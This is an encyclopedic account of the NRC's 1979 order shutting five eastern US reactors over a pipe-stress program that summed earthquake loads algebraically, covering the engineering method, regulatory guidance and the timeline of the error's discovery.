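# The NRC's 1979 Shutdown of Five Reactors over an Error in Earthquake Stress Calculations

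## The five reactors and what their licences assumed about earthquakes

On 13 March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five power reactors in the eastern United States into cold shutdown, a state in which the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water has fallen below its boiling point. The five were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Harold Denton, who headed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, signed the orders and allowed 48 hours. He issued them because of an error in a computer program that engineers had used years earlier to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on the plants' pipes. The program added up the loads in a way that let some of them cancel. Denton (1979) wrote that public health and safety required the plants to stay shut until somebody redid the calculations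 with a sound program. None of the plants had been struck by an earthquake or had an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island came fifteen days later and had nothing to do with earthquakes.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) described the program's method as "potentially unconservative", meaning that it could err on the unsafe side. The notice went to every holder of a reactor licence or construction permit ten days after the orders.

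### What an operating licence rests on

A utility needs an operating licence from the NRC to run a power reactor in the United States, and the NRC calls a utility that holds one the licensee. The main part of the application is a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and gives calculations meant to show that it meets the criteria in federal regulations. The NRC must be satisfied that it does before the plant can run.

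Utilities leave most of these calculations to contractors. A vendor such as Westinghouse supplies the reactor, and an architect-engineer designs the plant around it, including the buildings and most of the pipes. Stone and Webster was the architect-engineer for all five plants. The application for Beaver Valley 1 specified the pipe-stress program, according to the NRC's *Order to Show Cause* for that plant, so the regulator had accepted the faulty method as part of the application.

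Engineers can test whether a relay or a motor will work in an earthquake by bolting it to a shaking table, but they cannot test the pipework of a finished power station this way. Stevenson (2003), in *Historical Development of the Seismic Requirements for Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, describes the usual practice as testing equipment to show that it will operate and analysing structures to show that they will hold together. The evidence for the pipes was therefore almost entirely calculation, since none of the plants had been through the earthquake it was designed for. Such calculations had only recently become practical. By Stevenson's account, it took about 150 hours to work out by hand how a structure with just five independent ways of moving would vibrate, and computer programs for the job became generally available only around 1967, five years before Surry 1 and Maine Yankee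 entered commercial service.

The NRC audited such calculations but usually did not repeat them. According to an account of its practice that the NRC (1979) sent to Congressman John Dingell that June, the staff had required applicants since the early 1970s to describe and verify their structural programs, which applicants did by running them on simple test problems. When Westinghouse submitted a set of its programs in 1976, the staff reviewed them "as thoroughly as possible without actually performing computer calculations", with one exception. The staff had recognised in 1973 that stress programs were multiplying and that it would have to examine all of them. In 1974 it planned a set of standard problems with independently worked answers, against which it could check any program. Brookhaven National Laboratory published the first five problems in December 1977, when all five plants were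 already in service.

When the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed the five plants, it had no specific guidance on how to combine earthquake loads, and design firms did it in at least three ways. Guidance came in December 1974, in Regulatory Guide 1.92. The NRC acknowledged in its *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* that its staff did not then check whether earlier plants had relied on methods that the guide ruled out. The guide covered applications docketed after April 1975. Beaver Valley 1 entered service in the autumn of 1976 but kept the old method because its application was older.

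This was a reasonable approach for a small agency with many applications to review, but its obvious weakness was that the NRC had no independent results to compare with the licensee's. If an architect-engineer's program had an error that simple test problems did not expose, the licensee and the NRC were both relying on the same wrong number.

### The earthquakes in the design

General Design Criterion 2, one of the basic requirements in the NRC's rules, says that systems important to safety must withstand natural events such as earthquakes and floods and still function. Federal regulations do not require a plant to survive every conceivable earthquake. The strength of earthquake it must withstand is set for each site and given as two figures.

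The larger earthquake, which is the one that matters for safety, is the design basis earthquake, which the NRC also calls the safe shutdown earthquake. The NRC explained to Hart that a plant must come through it with the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's coolant intact, the operators able to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down, and the equipment that prevents or limits a dangerous release of radiation still working. The plant need not be able to generate electricity afterwards. The smaller is the operating basis earthquake, during which the plant should be able to keep running. If the shaking exceeds it, the licensee must shut the plant down and may restart it only after showing the NRC that nothing necessary for safe operation has suffered functional damage.

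Designers set these figures without using probabilities. According to Stevenson, in the early 1960s they mostly followed the national building code, and five American plants had no earthquake requirements. From 1966 they began to take the largest earthquake on record within about 200 miles and suppose that it happened at the site. This typically gave a ground motion four to eight times as strong as the building code's. At Connecticut Yankee, for example, designers began with a peak ground acceleration of 0.03 g (3% of the acceleration of gravity), but engineers re-evaluated the plant for 0.17 g in 1966, when construction was well under way. The supposed earthquake was later called the design basis earthquake. Its peak acceleration was 0.15 g at Surry and FitzPatrick, 0.125 g at Beaver Valley and 0.10 g at Maine Yankee. The operating basis earthquake was about half as strong at each.

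The orders of March 1979 concerned a problem in the later steps, which calculate whether a pipe can withstand the shaking, and left these figures unchanged. Engineers first calculate how the ground's motion moves the building, then how the building's motion moves the pipe, and from that how much stress the pipe and its supports must bear. They add the stress from other loads, such as the pipe's weight and the pressure inside it, and compare the total with the allowable stress set by the engineering code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). That limit is below the stress at which a pipe would fail, so the design has a margin.

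Because of the margin, a pipe could withstand an earthquake even if its stress had been miscalculated or was calculated to exceed the limit. The NRC cautioned Hart that such analyses do not predict the exact stress in a pipe during an earthquake and only supply magnitudes to design by. But a result below the limit gives no reason to think that a pipe would hold if the result comes from a faulty program, and in March 1979 the plants had many such results. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told Dingell that the ability to shut a plant down safely in an earthquake was an important requirement, and that the agency was concerned because this ability "was not assured".

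### Pipes, coolant and redundancy

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because radioactive fission products in its fuel continue to decay. Water flowing through pipes must carry that heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor can lose water faster than its ordinary systems can replace it, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. Every plant has an emergency core cooling system to pump in water when this happens, but that system also depends on pipes.

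The NRC's term "safety-related piping" covers both lines whose rupture could start an accident and lines that operators would need to control one. A pipe expands as it heats, so designers cannot simply clamp it in place. They hang it from supports that carry its weight, and at some points they add snubbers, which let the pipe move slowly as it warms but lock when it moves suddenly. A complete analysis has to show that the pipe, its supports and the nozzles where it joins other equipment all stay within their limits.

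Nuclear designers rely on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, often with redundant systems inside a layer, so that one failure does not by itself lead to a release of radiation. Suppose that each of two emergency pumps fails once in a hundred demands. If they fail independently, both fail together only once in ten thousand demands. But if whatever disables one always disables the other, both fail once in a hundred demands, and the second pump adds no protection.

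An earthquake can damage several systems at once because it shakes every pipe in the plant. Engineers ordinarily make each system strong enough to withstand the design basis earthquake by itself. At these five plants, the evidence for that strength came from one program, and its error could affect both a coolant line and the emergency line that backed it up. The NRC told Hart that a single event could therefore cause a loss-of-coolant accident and knock out the emergency cooling that protects against it. Denton gave the same explanation to P. W. Hussey, the president of a company in Maine, who had telegraphed President Carter about the orders. Denton wrote that an earthquake "of not extremely low likelihood" could both cause an accident and prevent the safety systems from coping with it.

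This argument soundly shows that the reactors could not count on one system working if another failed. But it includes no estimate of how often such an earthquake occurs or how many pipes would have failed in one, and Denton's phrase about likelihood is too vague to provide either. In the orders themselves he was more guarded, and wrote only that the basic defence in depth "may be compromised".

### The five units

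Most American reactors of this generation were custom-designed and custom-built, according to the Congressional Research Service, so they differed a good deal from one another. These five were a mixed group even by that standard. Four were pressurized water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to separate steam generators. Westinghouse supplied the reactors at Beaver Valley and Surry, and Combustion Engineering supplied the one at Maine Yankee. FitzPatrick had a General Electric boiling water reactor, in which steam forms inside the reactor vessel. FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee stood on bedrock and the other three on soil. Stone and Webster had worked on all five and used its pipe-stress program for them.

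The sizes and operating states below come from *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (Scott, Queener and Kukielka, 1981), the annual record that Oak Ridge National Laboratory compiled for the NRC.

| Unit | Owner | State | Type | Net capacity (electric) | On 13 March 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1 | Duquesne Light, Ohio Edison, Pennsylvania Power | Pennsylvania | Pressurized water | 817 MW | Off since 9 March, over the piping question |
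| FitzPatrick | Power Authority of New York | New York | Boiling water | 800 MW | In operation; stopped 15 March |
| Maine Yankee | Maine Yankee Atomic Power | Maine | Pressurized water | 810 MW | In operation; stopped 15 March |
| Surry 1 | Virginia Electric and Power | Virginia | Pressurized water | 775 MW | In operation; stopped 15 March |
| Surry 2 | Virginia Electric and Power | Virginia | Pressurized water | 775 MW | Off since 4 February, for refuelling and new steam generators |

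The NRC's orders stopped three reactors that were running and barred two others from restarting, so the usual description, that it shut down five, is slightly overstated. Beaver Valley 1's licensee had suspended operation four days before the orders, the day after NRC staff learned of the error at a meeting. Surry 2 was still out of service at the end of the year because of the work on its steam generators, so the order can have made little practical difference there. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press, put the capacity of all five at 4,107 megawatts. The three that were running had a combined capacity of 2,385 megawatts, based on the slightly lower net figures in the table.

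## How earthquake stress in pipes was calculated, and where the calculation went wrong

Stone and Webster's program used the response spectrum method, which engineers still use to estimate how pipes and buildings respond to earthquakes. An analyst models the pipe as a set of masses and springs, finds the patterns in which the model naturally vibrates, and looks up how strongly each pattern would respond to shaking in each direction. Finally, the analyst combines these responses into a single load. The program incorrectly combined the loads from different directions of shaking.

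### Masses, springs and modes

A pipe's weight is spread along its whole length, which makes its motion hard to calculate exactly. Engineers therefore model the pipe as a limited number of masses, with springs representing the lengths of pipe between them. They model buildings the same way. *Seismic Design*, an appendix to Beaver Valley Power Station's safety analysis report, represents the containment, the concrete building around the reactor, with 13 masses: one for the dome, six for the cylindrical wall, one for the foundation mat and five for the structures inside. Two of the springs represent the soil's resistance to sliding and rocking.

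Pipes have bends and branches, so each mass in a pipe model can move along three axes and rotate about them. Fully describing the model's position therefore takes six numbers per mass.

If someone pulled such a model out of shape and let go, it would usually vibrate in a complicated way. But for certain starting shapes, every mass would swing back and forth at the same frequency. Each of these shapes is a mode, and the computer finds them by solving

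Kφ = ω²Mφ

where K describes the stiffness of the springs, M the masses, φ the shape of the mode and ω its frequency. Any motion of the model is a sum of its modes, and each mode responds to shaking as if it were one mass on one spring. An analyst can therefore replace one large problem with many small ones.

Shaking in a given direction excites some modes strongly and others hardly at all. The measure of this is the participation factor,

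Γ = φᵀMr / φᵀMφ

where r describes how the masses would move if the whole model shifted rigidly in that direction. The factor can be positive or negative. Its sign depends partly on which way along the axis the analyst has chosen to call positive, so an analyst who calls west positive instead of east reverses the sign for that direction of shaking.

### Reading the peak from a spectrum

To make a response spectrum, an engineer calculates how a simple oscillator, one mass on one spring, would move during a recorded ground motion, and keeps only the largest movement. Repeating this for oscillators of many frequencies gives a curve of peak response against frequency. Designers use smoothed curves of this kind, scaled to the earthquake chosen for the site. At Beaver Valley, the vertical curve was two-thirds as high as the horizontal one.

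Pipe analysts need a second set of curves, for the floors and walls that hold the pipes. A very stiff pipe moves with its supports. But if a pipe's natural frequency is close to the building's, it resonates and moves much more than the floor does.

The peak response in mode n to shaking in direction j is then a product of three numbers:

peak response = φₙ × Γₙⱼ × Sⱼ(ωₙ)

Sⱼ(ωₙ) is the value read from the curve for direction j at the mode's frequency. The program uses these movements to calculate the forces and bending moments at each point of the pipe. The mode shape and the participation factor can each be negative, but the spectrum value is a magnitude, so it is always positive.

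The alternative is a time-history analysis, which follows the pipe's movement from moment to moment through an entire earthquake record. It takes much more work, and the NRC wrote in *Combining Modal Responses and Spatial Components in Seismic Response Analysis* (2012), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.92, that usually only a major equipment system would justify the effort. The response spectrum method is simpler because it leaves out timing. In a draft of its plan for reviewing licence applications, the NRC (1996) noted that the method loses the phase relationship between modes and that analysts can determine only each mode's maximum response. It also loses the timing between responses to different directions of shaking, so an analyst knows how large each peak is, but not when it occurs or which way the pipe is moving at that moment in response to the other directions.

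### Three ways of combining peaks

Suppose that R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the peak values of the same load at the same point, each caused by a different direction of shaking. As the first section noted, design firms combined such loads in at least three ways:

- Algebraic summation: R = |R₁ + R₂ + R₃|
- Absolute summation: R = |R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|
- Square root of the sum of the squares (SRSS): R = √(R₁² + R₂² + R₃²)

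If horizontal shaking gives a peak of 10 and vertical shaking gives −8, the algebraic result is 2, the absolute result is 18 and the SRSS result is 12.8. With only one direction of shaking, all three formulas give the same answer.

Absolute summation assumes that every peak arrives at the same moment and acts in the same direction. It cannot underestimate the combined load but usually overestimates it. SRSS assumes that the peaks are unlikely to coincide. Its result is at least the largest single peak and at most the absolute sum.

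Structural Mechanics Associates' *Study to Demonstrate the Generic Applicability of SRSS Combination of Dynamic Responses* (1981) traces the SRSS method to a 1951 proposal by the engineer Emilio Rosenblueth. By the time of the study, it was the preferred method in earthquake engineering, with a few exceptions. But it gives an estimate, which the true peak can exceed. In the study, prepared for General Electric, the firm took 167 pairs of calculated load histories from boiling water reactors and shifted the two histories in each pair relative to each other in time. In the worst case, the median combined peak was less than 10% above the SRSS value. The pairs combined different kinds of load, such as an earthquake and the discharge of a relief valve, so they are only indirect evidence about combining the three directions of one earthquake.

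Analysts must combine modes as well as directions, and they commonly use SRSS for both. Beaver Valley's engineers compared the response spectrum method, with modes combined this way, to a time-history analysis of the containment building for the same artificial earthquake. The time history gave an overturning moment at the base that was 3% higher and a shear force where the dome meets the wall that was 20% higher. Lower in the building, the response spectrum method gave the larger force. Errors of this size are normal for a method that discards the timing.

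Algebraic summation, by contrast, can produce a total of zero. Loads of 10 and −10 would cancel, and the analyst would record no earthquake load at a point where each direction of shaking alone produced a large one.

### Where the signs lose their meaning

Stone and Webster treated its program as proprietary, but ADLPIPE, another program that used algebraic summation, is well documented. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little licensed it to engineering companies. In April 1979, I. W. Dingwell of that firm sent the NRC a memorandum with the program's mathematics attached, and the NRC included it in its answers to Senator Hart. The memorandum shows the exact step where the error enters.

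The derivation starts correctly, from the response of one mode over time. In simplified notation:

q(t) = Γ₁u₁(t) + Γ₂u₂(t) + Γ₃u₃(t)

Here q(t) is the size of the mode's motion at time t, and u₁(t), u₂(t) and u₃(t) are the responses of a simple oscillator to the three directions of shaking. Each response has a definite sign at every instant, so if one direction of shaking pushes the pipe up while another pushes it down, one response should be subtracted from the other.

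The derivation then replaces each changing response with its largest magnitude, D, which is the value that the spectrum provides:

q = Γ₁D₁ + Γ₂D₂ + Γ₃D₃

This second equation does not follow from the first. Each D is the size of a peak without its sign, and the three peaks generally occur at different times. The only signs left are those of the participation factors, which describe how the mode responds to a push in the positive direction along each axis. These signs do not indicate whether the ground is moving in the positive direction along all three axes at once. In the earlier example, the vertical load of −8 could equally be +8 when the horizontal load reaches 10, because an oscillating pipe swings both ways.

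A time-history analysis avoids this problem because the program adds the loads with their signs at each time step, then finds the largest total in the whole record. The NRC's orders therefore allowed algebraic addition in "far more complex" time-history analyses and otherwise called for absolute summation or a technique such as SRSS.

Even a time-history analysis can repeat the mistake if the analyst uses one record for all three directions and changes only its size. The ground then moves back and forth along a single line, so loads that cancel at one moment cancel throughout the earthquake. In its 1979 bulletin *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping*, the NRC asked all licensees and holders of construction permits to report time-history analyses that had combined the directions algebraically without using statistically independent motions. It also asked about spectrum analyses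 that had added the peaks of different modes algebraically, which ignores timing in the same way.

### Which pipes the error affected

Loads can cancel only if they act along the same line or turn the pipe about the same axis. Little cancellation can occur in a straight horizontal pipe, because sideways shaking bends it sideways and vertical shaking bends it up and down. The program therefore has no two loads in the same direction to add together.

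Where a pipe bends from vertical to horizontal, sideways shaking can swing the vertical length and so lift or lower the end of the horizontal length. Vertical shaking also lifts and lowers that end, so the program has two vertical loads for the same point, possibly with opposite signs. The NRC said the error became significant in pipe runs of this kind, where horizontal shaking also produced vertical loads and vertical shaking also produced horizontal ones.

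The agency expected the largest differences to be in local stresses at pipe supports, restraints, and welded attachments. But it thought there could also be many areas of high stress in the pipes themselves.

According to a table that the NRC sent Hart, the original designs of all five plants considered two components of earthquake motion at a time, which the orders describe as one horizontal and one vertical. ADLPIPE could add three components, which allows more combinations of signs but does not change the kind of error.

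### A worked example

Dingwell's attachments included a short paper, *Dynamic Stress Analysis by ADLPIPE*, apparently from 1974. It compares several ways of combining loads at one point in a sample pipe system. The loads are moments, meaning the bending or twisting effect of a force. The table below shows the moment about the x axis for each of the three modes in the example. All the figures come from the paper except the absolute sums, which were calculated from the entries above them.

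| Moment about x | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From shaking in direction X | −47,467 | −27,343 | 101,890 |
| From shaking in direction Y | −153,624 | 159,117 | −29,914 |
| From shaking in direction Z | −27,185 | −851,446 | −8,862 |
| Algebraic sum | −228,276 | −719,672 | 63,114 |
| SRSS | 163,071 | 866,617 | 106,559 |
| Absolute sum | 228,276 | 1,037,906 | 140,666 |

In mode 1 all three contributions are negative, so the algebraic sum has the same magnitude as the absolute sum and is 40% larger than the SRSS result. In mode 3 the contributions from Y and Z offset part of the contribution from X, and the algebraic sum is 41% below the SRSS result. The program could therefore overstate or understate a load, which is presumably why the NRC called the method "potentially unconservative". It also means that nobody could correct the old results by multiplying them all by a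 single safety factor.

ADLPIPE combined the directions algebraically within each mode, then combined the modes by SRSS. This gave a moment about x of 757,641, compared with 888,241 when SRSS is used for both steps. The difference was larger for the moment about z, which was 944,098 compared with 1,512,670. The totals for all three axes were 1,218,031 and 1,761,701, so using SRSS for both steps gave a total about 1.45 times as large.

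The earthquake moment is only one part of the total stress in the pipe, so the program did not necessarily understate the total by the same proportion. Whether the corrected total exceeded the allowable stress depended on how much margin the original design had at that point.

The paper also adds the modes by magnitude instead of using SRSS. With SRSS for the directions, this raised the total to 2,147,615, or 1.76 times ADLPIPE's result. An engineer in the early 1970s could get very different earthquake loads for the same pipe and earthquake, depending on the formula.

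### "Unconservative but realistic"

Dingwell concluded in the paper that the existing version of ADLPIPE was "unconservative but realistic". The defence was that the program treated an earthquake as motion along a single line. If the ground moves along one line, the components of its motion in the three directions rise and fall together. Each mode then responds to them in phase, so adding their effects with their signs is correct.

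If the three ground motions are the same motion multiplied by different positive constants, the three oscillator responses peak at the same instant, and the program's second equation gives the right answer.

The program's design also had a practical reason. According to the 1979 memorandum, which the NRC attached to its answers, Dingwell developed the method for structures that stood at an angle to the coordinate axes. If an engineer wanted to simulate shaking at right angles to one of the walls, the program would split that motion into two horizontal components, whose effects should be added algebraically. For other cases, users could analyse each direction separately and combine the results themselves. The problem arose when a user entered three directions in a single run, because the program then printed only the algebraic totals.

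But the defence fails as a basis for design even if earthquakes do move along a single line, because nobody knows in advance which line. Motion that goes east as it rises is as plausible as motion that goes west. Three components of fixed size allow four such lines, since reversing all three at once gives the same line. A user who entered three positive spectrum values analysed only one of the four.

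The ADLPIPE example gives enough figures to calculate the other three. The table shows the total moment when the contribution from one direction of shaking changes sign in every mode and everything else stays as in the paper.

| Direction reversed | Total moment | Compared with SRSS |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (ADLPIPE's result) | 1,218,000 | 31% lower |
| Z | 1,546,000 | 12% lower |
| Y | 2,031,000 | 15% higher |
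| X | 2,101,000 | 19% higher |

ADLPIPE's result was the lowest of the four. If the same earthquake had moved along the least favourable line, the moment on a pipe designed for that result would have been 73% larger. An analyst who happened to define the X axis in the opposite direction and entered the same spectra would have obtained the highest figure for the same pipe.

Squaring these four numbers, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives the SRSS total, because every term that depends on a sign cancels in the average. SRSS therefore gives a sensible middle value when the signs are unknown. It does not cover the worst of the four, and a designer who wanted to cover it would have to calculate all four or use absolute summation.

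The assumption of a single line is also doubtful in itself. In the same paper, Dingwell wrote that "realistically, the earthquake acts as three different earthquakes", and recommended SRSS within each mode when the phase relationships are unknown. This is hard to reconcile with Dingwell's description, on the same page, of the single-line method as realistic. Dingwell ended the paper by promising to introduce other techniques as a consensus formed.

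By 1979 Dingwell was also arguing that cancellation within individual modes would matter less once the program combined the modes by SRSS. Dingwell accepted that the load in one mode could fall to zero, but expected the total to stay within about 33% of the full SRSS result. In the example, the overall total is 31% below that result, but the moment about z is 38% below, because mode 3 supplies most of it and the directions partly cancel in that mode. The 33% figure is not a mathematical limit, because if a single mode supplies nearly all the load at some point in a pipe, combining the modes does little to offset the cancellation.

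Arthur D. Little had tested ADLPIPE at length, and the memorandum lists comparisons with hand calculations, published problems and other programs. One dynamic test used a model by the engineer D. Young. The firm noted that Young's formulas applied only to shaking in one direction, so this test could not expose an error in combining directions. The firm had also used a separate program to check how ADLPIPE summed moments within and between modes. That check could confirm that ADLPIPE carried out its formula correctly, but not that the formula was right for an earthquake.

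### Regulatory Guide 1.92

Regulatory Guide 1.92 first appeared in December 1974. Like other NRC regulatory guides, it describes methods that the agency's staff will accept, but applicants who can justify another method may use it instead. Duquesne Light, the utility that ran Beaver Valley 1, later said the guide required more conservative ways of combining loads within a mode than the plant's original program used.

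The agency revised the guide in 1976. Under the revised guide, analysts using the response spectrum method were to calculate the response to each of the three directional components separately and combine the responses by SRSS. In February 1977, Arthur D. Little added an option to ADLPIPE that followed the revised guide, but kept the program's earlier features, so the old method remained available.

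In Revision 3, dated October 2012, the NRC kept the 1976 rule for directions and allowed one alternative, the 100-40-40 rule. Under this rule an analyst takes the largest of the three directional responses in full and adds 40% of each of the other two, ignoring their signs. The result can range from 1% lower than SRSS to 16% higher. For the moment about x in the ADLPIPE example, it would be about 987,000, or 11% above the SRSS figure of 888,241.

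For time-history analyses, the guide permits algebraic addition of the three directions at each time step if the ground motions are statistically independent. In a response spectrum analysis, it also calls for algebraic addition when an analyst combines the responses of very stiff modes to one direction of shaking. These modes follow the motion of their supports and so move in step with one another, which means the analyst knows their relative timing. For modes that vibrate at their own frequencies, the guide uses SRSS if the frequencies are well separated. If they are close together, it uses a formula that accounts for how strongly the modes' motions are correlated.

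Revision 3 of the NRC's *Combining Modal Responses and Spatial Components in Seismic Response Analysis* was still current when the agency's staff reviewed it in May 2018. The staff wanted more research on several points, including how to apply the 100-40-40 rule when a design formula depends on more than one load, such as the compression and bending of a column. They noted that SRSS did not have this problem.

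## How the error came to light, October 1978 to March 1979

Stone and Webster came across the first sign of the error by accident. In 1978 it was planning to change Beaver Valley 1's safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor after a loss of coolant, to give the pumps enough pressure at their inlets. Its engineers needed data on the pipes, so they entered the system's six-inch lines in NUPIPE, the program they used for current work. The plant's original design had relied on the faulty program, PSTRESS, which the NRC also called PIPESTRESS. The firm now had some of the same pipes in both programs, which combined earthquake loads differently.

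The fullest record of what followed is a chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congressman Dingell. Staff compiled it from what they knew on 17 March 1979 and warned that it might be inaccurate about events before 8 March. Its earliest entries, for October 1978, are based on what a Duquesne Light representative remembered.

### Fourteen heavy valves

After the engineers began using NUPIPE, a vendor reported that check valves in the safety injection system were heavier than the designers had assumed. A check valve lets water flow in only one direction. Its weight affects how the pipe vibrates in an earthquake and how much load the pipe's supports must carry. Stone and Webster had to correct the assumed weights of 14 valves.

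Wrong valve weights were common in the industry. NRC staff gave several reasons at a public meeting with two of the commissioners in June 1979, the *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors*. Some drawings showed weights that engineers had estimated before the valves were built. A utility that needed a valve for 500 pounds per square inch might accept a stronger, heavier one from stock, and nobody then checked the effect on the pipe. The manufacturer Velan did not cover weight in its quality assurance programme, so a licensee that asked for the true figure could still get a wrong one. Of the 65 plants that had answered an NRC bulletin on the subject, 48 used Velan's valves, and they needed only minor modifications.

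The extra weight made little difference at Beaver Valley either. Stone and Webster put the correct figures into NUPIPE and concluded that the pipes and their hangers did not need to be changed. But the analysis also showed excessive local stress at several anchors, which the firm attributed to mistakes in the hand calculations behind the original design. The firm told the station manager on 2 October 1978.

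### Three explanations

Duquesne Light spent most of October trying to find out what the mistakes were. The station superintendent asked for specifics on 2 October, and the company asked again on 13 and 23 October. On 25 October Stone and Webster staff visited the plant and said that one safety injection line would be significantly overstressed. Duquesne Light then telephoned Region I, the NRC's office for the northeastern states.

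In its first report, a day later, the company attributed the problem to hand calculations and said it affected only one of six flow paths. Region I told headquarters that stress at five points could exceed the limit if the system had to operate during a design basis earthquake. Duquesne Light planned to improve the supports before it started the reactor in mid-November.

On 9 November the company withdrew this account. It wrote that it had thought the designers calculated the stresses only by hand, but that they had later used a computer and found the stresses acceptable. A week later Region I reported that the plant had no inadequately supported piping after all.

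This all-clear seems to have come from the faulty program, PSTRESS. According to an attachment to Duquesne Light's next report, Stone and Webster had reviewed the lines in 1974 to account for how builders had installed them, and had entered two of the six in PSTRESS. When the firm ran PSTRESS again with the correct valve weights, the stresses were acceptable. If that was the computer analysis Duquesne Light meant on 9 November, the company had used the faulty program to dismiss a warning that the newer program had helped produce.

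The next report, dated 6 December, gave a third version, in which Stone and Webster had found a real but small problem. One safety injection line had needed an extra snubber and a redesigned support, and Duquesne Light wrote that the work was "satisfactorily completed". The company attributed the overstress to differences between PSTRESS and the chart-based hand method. NRC staff understood that two of the three lines analysed had given unsatisfactory results, and that the changes to one had also relieved the stress in the other.

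The same attachment compared PSTRESS with NUPIPE. The models had similar geometry, but they distributed the pipe's mass differently and assumed different stiffnesses for its supports. They also differed in "force summation (intra-modal)", meaning how they combined loads within a single mode. Duquesne Light did not describe either formula, but wrote that NUPIPE's techniques were more conservative, that Regulatory Guide 1.92 had since required them for newer plants, and that the PSTRESS methods were acceptable for plants of Beaver Valley's generation. It added that all the computerised stress analysis of the plant's Category I pipes, the ones that must survive the design basis earthquake, used the PSTRESS methods.

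In hindsight, the attachment contained most of what the NRC needed to know. But Duquesne Light had presented the difference between the programs as one between an older standard and a stricter new one. Regulators often let existing plants keep to an older standard because they consider its margin adequate, even if a larger one would be better. They could not assume an adequate margin here, because the older program's formula could make a large load disappear from the calculation.

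Duquesne Light's assurances about other pipes had the same weakness. Stone and Webster had identified 103 lines, between 2½ and 6 inches in diameter, that its designers had analysed by hand. It had reviewed 55 and found them acceptable. For the other 48, Duquesne Light cited the PSTRESS results from 1974.

### The inspector's questions

An inspector from Region I visited the plant between 31 October and 3 November, within days of the first report. He asked how anyone could know that the error affected only the points already identified, only the safety injection system, or only Beaver Valley. Everyone still believed that the mistake lay in a few hand calculations. His questions were good ones either way, because a design firm that has used a bad method once has probably used it elsewhere.

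Region I followed up at the plant in mid-November but found no information there. The inspector then telephoned on four consecutive working days, from 30 November to 5 December. Duquesne Light's report followed on 6 December.

On 11 December he called the plant again and asked the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, Denton's office, for someone to discuss technical questions with. Between 18 and 20 December he went through Stone and Webster's detailed report and discussed it with representatives of both companies. On 22 December he telephoned Denton's staff with his remaining questions, and they agreed that there might be a problem.

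The inspector worked for the Office of Inspection and Enforcement, but the engineers who could judge a computer program worked for Denton. So on 18 January 1979 Region I mailed a memorandum to its own headquarters and asked it to forward the information to Denton's office. Region I wanted somebody to reconcile the conflicting results, to make sure the design methods were "neither incorrect nor unconservative". It also asked whether the licensee should review other pipes.

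The inspector gave a copy directly to Denton's project manager for the plant on 23 January. Around 2 February the two men found that nobody had formally transferred responsibility for the problem, and the project manager asked for engineering support. In a conference call on 1 March the NRC asked for a computer run. Stone and Webster had a policy against handing over such proprietary data but agreed to bring a run to a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland.

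The table divides up the 134 days between Duquesne Light's first telephone call to the NRC and that meeting.

| Period | Days | What the parties were doing |
|---|---:|---|
| 25 October to 6 December | 42 | The NRC was waiting for a full explanation |
| 6 to 22 December | 16 | The inspector was studying the report and consulting Denton's staff |
| 22 December to 1 March | 69 | NRC offices were passing the question between them |
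| 1 to 8 March | 7 | Stone and Webster was preparing to bring its computer run |

Stone and Webster's secrecy therefore caused a delay of about a week at this stage, though it might have mattered more if the NRC had asked earlier. Slightly more than half of the time passed after NRC staff agreed that there might be a problem.

Denton told a Senate hearing on 16 March that the inspector, whom the chronology does not name, deserved much of the credit for bringing the error to his attention. When Senator Hart later asked for an assessment of any delays, the NRC repeated the praise and replied that its staff had moved "in a manner consistent with the safety significance perceived at the time". This is a fair description of November, when Duquesne Light was reporting that nothing was wrong, but a weaker defence of the NRC's pace in early 1979. Region I had raised the possibility of an unconservative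 design method by 18 January, and nobody at the NRC asked to see a computer run for another six weeks.

### The meeting of 8 March

Before the meeting, the NRC's engineers believed that both programs were sound and expected to find that someone had modelled the pipes badly or entered the wrong data. This was reasonable, because Duquesne Light had already reported that the two models differed in mass and support stiffness, and either could change the calculated stress.

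PSTRESS added the loads from horizontal and vertical shaking algebraically. According to the NRC's order for the plant, the licensee explained this and identified it as the reason the two programs disagreed.

Because the error was in the program, it cast doubt on every pipe that Stone and Webster had analysed with it, at every plant, whereas a modelling mistake would have cast doubt on only a few lines. The inspector had raised this possibility four months earlier. The engineers told their managers at once, and the managers met the two companies the same day. They asked Stone and Webster which plants and systems the error affected, how bad the results were likely to be, and how the firm would show that the plants could operate safely. The firm could not yet give definite answers.

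By the next day, a Friday, it had named FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee and the two Surry units. According to the NRC's information notice, the part of the program they all shared was a subroutine called SHOCK 2. The NRC notified the utilities and Chairman Hendrie. Duquesne Light put Beaver Valley in hot standby for the weekend, with the reactor hot but producing no power, and sent eight people to Stone and Webster's offices in Boston. Three NRC staff members went too.

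Stone and Webster devoted its computer full time to the Beaver Valley calculations and extended its employees' hours. On Saturday the NRC sent an assistant director to Boston, asked the reactors' suppliers whether they had used the same approach, and began drafting documents for possible action.

Until then, staff had thought the problem was limited to the pipe supports. The first results on Sunday, 11 March, indicated that it also affected some of the pipes. On Monday the NRC's team in Boston confirmed that stresses in pipes exceeded the allowable limits, and the agency told all the licensees that it would soon make a decision. It had taken more than four months to find out what the old program did, and the confirmation came four days later.

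The NRC received the programs only after the shutdown. Stone & Webster sent PSTRESS, NUPIPE and three versions of SHOCK with its *Application for Withholding Proprietary Information from Public Disclosure* (1979), a letter dated 6 April, and asked the agency to keep them confidential. Five weeks later, Stone & Webster (1979) told Denton that the listing of the earliest version, SHOCK 1, was a reconstruction.

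### Earlier chances to find it

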